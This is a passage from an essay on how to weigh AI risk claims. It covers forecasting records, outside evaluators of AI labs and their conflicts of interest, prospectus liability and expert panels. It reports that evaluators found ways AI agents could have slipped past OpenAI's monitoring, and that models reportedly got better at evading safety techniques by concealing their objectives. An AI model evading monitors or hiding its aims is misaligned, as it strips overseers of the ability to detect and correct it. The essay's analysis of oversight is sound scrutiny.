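which is lowest when p equals q. Someone who privately believes 10 percent expects a score of 0.09 if they say so and 0.13 if they say 30 percent. Deck and Tracy used a similar rule to pay a separate group for honest guesses about the jars. Of course, it only works on people who care about their score. A commentator who gains an audience by saying 30 percent may not.

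Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. In Todd's judgement, listeners should have expected whatever these leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

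| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
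| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. He is frank about this, but the review also supports a view he is known for. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030.

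How accurate company leaders look depends on which forecasts one counts and how strictly one grades them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what it calls the loudest predictions, and by September only one of the five that had come due was a hit. The misses included Dario Amodei on how much code AI would write by 2025 and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce that year. Five forecasts chosen for their loudness can't establish anyone's accuracy. The ledger's verdict also conflicts with Todd's less than it seems to, because a leader whose predictions come true a year late would look nearly right to Todd, but those predictions would count as misses in the ledger.

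Most of the questions in the table also depended on whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd explains that nobody could tell in early 2025. It did last, and anyone who had bet on that did well on mathematics, task length and revenue all at once. Because these successes share a cause, five of them count as roughly one and a half independent ones.

### Why a good record doesn't carry over to catastrophe

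A forecaster can predict test scores by extending a curve and checking it every few months. To predict human extinction, they also need to know whether very capable AI systems would pursue harmful aims, whether safeguards would stop them and whether people could recover from a failure. Accurate forecasts of FrontierMath scores are almost no evidence that someone can answer those questions. They don't even show that someone understands AI's effects on the economy. Todd and most other forecasters, including those who had badly underestimated the technology, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

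Waiting to see who is right doesn't help much either, because nobody would survive extinction to learn from it, and years without it can be weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 percent, and both spread the risk evenly over the decade. The chance of getting through nine years is then 91 percent on the first estimate and 99.1 percent on the second. After those nine years, a listener who initially thought the two researchers equally likely to be right should still give the more worried one a 48 percent chance.

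A good record of forecasting capabilities still supports part of a warning. A researcher who foresaw how quickly AI would learn to write code is worth listening to on when it will be able to do research unaided. Forecasters can also say what they expect to see before a disaster. In September, for example, Amodei said that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the internet might be only six to 12 months away (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). This forecast gives a time frame, but scoring it would also require a probability and an agreed way to establish that an AI had the capability without letting it attempt a takeover.

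### Letting outsiders inspect

Third-party evaluators can check what a company and its staff say about current models and safeguards. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee each from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI used to watch its AI agents for misbehaviour. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they could read internal code, documents and the system's configuration, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several ways that agents could in principle have avoided monitoring, along with some reassuring results.

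Constantin's *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (2026) reports that the pair worked under strict conditions. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI. The leaders of METR and Redwood received a 38-page version that OpenAI had redacted, and the public got a short account. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR had agreed in advance that OpenAI could remove anything it considered confidential or sensitive "in its sole discretion", and METR had no independent right to describe what was missing. But METR said it endorsed every finding it published.

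OpenAI told METR that it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't evaluated that claim. The public has an outsider's word that the flaws existed, but anyone worried about OpenAI's agents today needs to know whether they are gone, and for that there is only the company's word.

The terms vary a good deal between projects.

| Project | What the evaluators can examine | What the company can keep out of the public report | What evaluators can say about that |
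|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July 2026 | Code, documents and configuration of the monitoring system | Anything it considers confidential or sensitive | No independent right to describe it |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Evidence on how far AI speeds up the company's research | Any non-public information | Whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the limits affected conclusions |
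| Apollo Research at OpenAI, late 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How it affected conclusions |

The last column matters more than it might seem. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Readers can't inspect that evidence, but they know how much they are taking on trust because METR was free to tell them about the redactions.

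A clean report is much weaker evidence of safety if readers can't tell whether findings have been left out. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model is dangerous. If an evaluator as reliable as the neutral speaker in the worked example reports no serious problem, the listener's estimate should fall to about 10 percent. If the company could secretly remove half of all bad findings, the same report should lower the estimate only to 22 percent.

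Evaluators also depend on the company for access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI approves the evaluators' staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will publish which requests OpenAI declined. It will also give the full report, including what the public doesn't see, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside management. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo, a company that tests AI models for deception, can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

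Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo seems to have had this problem already. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, in early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's four-month project, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

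With good access, evaluators can test reports of events and some judgements of a company's behaviour, such as whether it monitors its agents as thoroughly as it claims. They have no special way to test a forecast. METR's staff could establish what OpenAI's monitoring missed in July, but their estimate of the chance of extinction would rely on judgement as much as Hubinger's does.

### Who pays the evaluators

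Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But it is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the announcement that money from a pooled fund or a government would be better. Auditors have worked under the same conflict of interest for decades, and those in Moore and colleagues' experiment leaned toward the client.

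Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of OpenAI's new evaluators. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire is said to have turned the idea down. That suggests independence, though OpenAI may renew its interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols.

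METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it large amounts of free computing on their models. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it now refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. METR's head, posting as elizabethbarnes, had earlier written that it was open to donations from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as those donations made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives.

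Bass (2026) argues that METR depends on Anthropic's success because Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, funds much of the AI safety field and holds Anthropic shares that Bass values at more than $7.7 billion. He even says that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, which METR's account of its funding contradicts. METR's list of named supporters doesn't include Good Ventures, but the list is incomplete. It does include pooled funds and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, much of whose money has come from Jaan Tallinn, another Anthropic investor. The weaker claim that some of METR's money comes from people who would be richer if Anthropic did well is therefore fair.

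By Bass's figure, a harsh report that cut Anthropic's value by 1 percent would cost the foundation $77 million. But METR would lose nothing unless a donor punished it, and donors who fund AI safety because they fear AI might well be pleased with a harsh report. As with employees' shares, it isn't clear whether the tie would make reports harsher or milder, let alone how much it should worry a listener.

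I find METR's social ties more troubling, partly because METR itself reports them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that rules for accountants would bar many such relationships. The Anthropic employee who considered giving up all their shares thought friends distorted their views more than money did, and the same could easily be true of evaluators.

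Gyges's other main objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. A law that guaranteed access would fix this, and public funding would remove much of the dependence on donors, but neither would change the social ties between evaluators and lab staff.

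### What a share prospectus can prove

Companies usually face no penalty for a misleading claim about AI risk, but they can face one when they sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its preliminary prospectus on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages describe risks to the business. Ortutay reported that SpaceX, a competitor in AI, had used 38 of more than 250 pages to describe its risks. Anthropic's risk pages include the planned warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

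US law makes such documents risky to get wrong. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a company's registration statement, which contains the prospectus, misstates an important fact when it takes effect. They can also sue if it leaves out a fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Investors don't have to prove the company intended to deceive them, and the company can't escape liability by showing it was careful. Its directors and the banks that manage the sale are liable too, unless they show they investigated properly.

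Damages depend on what investors lost, so the law punishes too little warning more than too much. Suppose a company sells shares at $100 and hides a danger. When the danger comes out, the price falls to $60, and buyers can claim up to $40 a share. If the company instead exaggerates the danger, so that the shares sell for $90 and later rise to $100, the buyers have made money and can't claim anything. People the warning scared off can't sue under Section 11 either, because they never bought shares.

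A lawyer will therefore recommend mentioning almost any danger that might later bring a complaint. If a company would include a warning of extinction with probability 0.99 when the danger was real and 0.95 when it wasn't, a reader who thought the danger had a 10 percent chance of being real should raise that to only about 10.4 percent after seeing the warning. The fear of scaring off investors restrains companies a little, but not much if investors ignore the warnings, as the analysts quoted earlier suggested.

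Anthropic's wording is careful, too. In its sentence on existential risk, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full, the company says that people inside and outside it have raised concerns about the danger, a statement that would be true even if the concerns were baseless.

The more informative passages are about the present. Anthropic stated that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and that people had already got around its safeguards. It also said that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). These are statements of fact that a company has little reason to invent, and it has a legal reason not to describe them as mere possibilities.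 In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors go ahead with a lawsuit accusing Alphabet, Google's parent company, of presenting a risk as hypothetical when it had already come about.

Liability should also make reassurance more believable. If a company stated in its prospectus that no model had ever escaped its control, the claim would deserve more trust than it would in a blog post. The law gives opinions more leeway. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it proves wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. A company therefore takes much less legal risk by writing "we believe our safeguards are adequate" than by writing "our safeguards have never failed".

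The law mainly tests claims about events inside a company and about the company's conduct where documents can prove it. It can do little about forecasts of catastrophe. No court would hear a case after human extinction, and the damages from a much smaller catastrophe could still exceed what a company could pay. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

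### Panels of experts

Governments have tried to make risk assessments less dependent on any one speaker by asking panels to write them. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose potential conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff can't join.

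The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, relies more on separating roles. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and governments nominate an advisory panel. AI company staff can comment on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report decide what goes in.

These rules deal with different problems. A limit of two members per affiliation stops one company's staff from dominating the UN panel, which disclosure wouldn't do. Letting company staff review a text but not control it uses their knowledge, though a reviewer can still steer writers away from a topic. Neither approach deals well with donors. Ahmed reported links between the UN panel and people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and those links could exist even if every member worked somewhere different and owned no shares.

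Panels can separate well-supported reports of events from rumours and show how far experts disagree about a forecast, but they can't investigate a company's conduct without access to its records. A panel that has to agree on every sentence may also settle for vague ones, so a listener would learn more if each member gave a separate probability and the panel published the spread.

### Agreeing on a test in advance

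In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and commit beforehand to what each result would mean. This would have helped the research on disclosure, where Cain and Banker dismissed rival experiments after the results were known, arguing that the advisers' lies were too obvious. If both sides had first agreed on how obvious the lies should be, neither could have rejected the outcome so easily, and readers wouldn't have needed to consider whose earlier work was at stake.

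The same approach could work for the dispute between Hubinger and Cal Newport over whether AI can take over AI research. METR's October assessment at Anthropic looked at a closely related question, but much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. If a sceptic and a worried employee had agreed in advance on what would count as a large acceleration, the same evidence might have resolved part of their disagreement.

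Agreeing on a test wouldn't necessarily have brought them together. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and an employee thinks it is 20 percent. They agree on a test that AI would pass with probability 0.6 if catastrophe is coming and 0.1 if it isn't. If AI passes, the sceptic should move to about 6 percent and the employee to 60 percent, so the gap between them grows in percentage points. If it fails, the sceptic should drop to just under half a percent and the employee to 10 percent. Either way, both have agreed in advance how far they should move, and an audience can hold them to it.

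It is hard to find a test that both sides accept. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change society gradually, and their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. They also think that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. Opponents like these may disagree about what a test result would be evidence of. They would probably make the most progress by starting with a narrow factual question, such as whether a model can complete a particular research project without help, and discussing extinction later.
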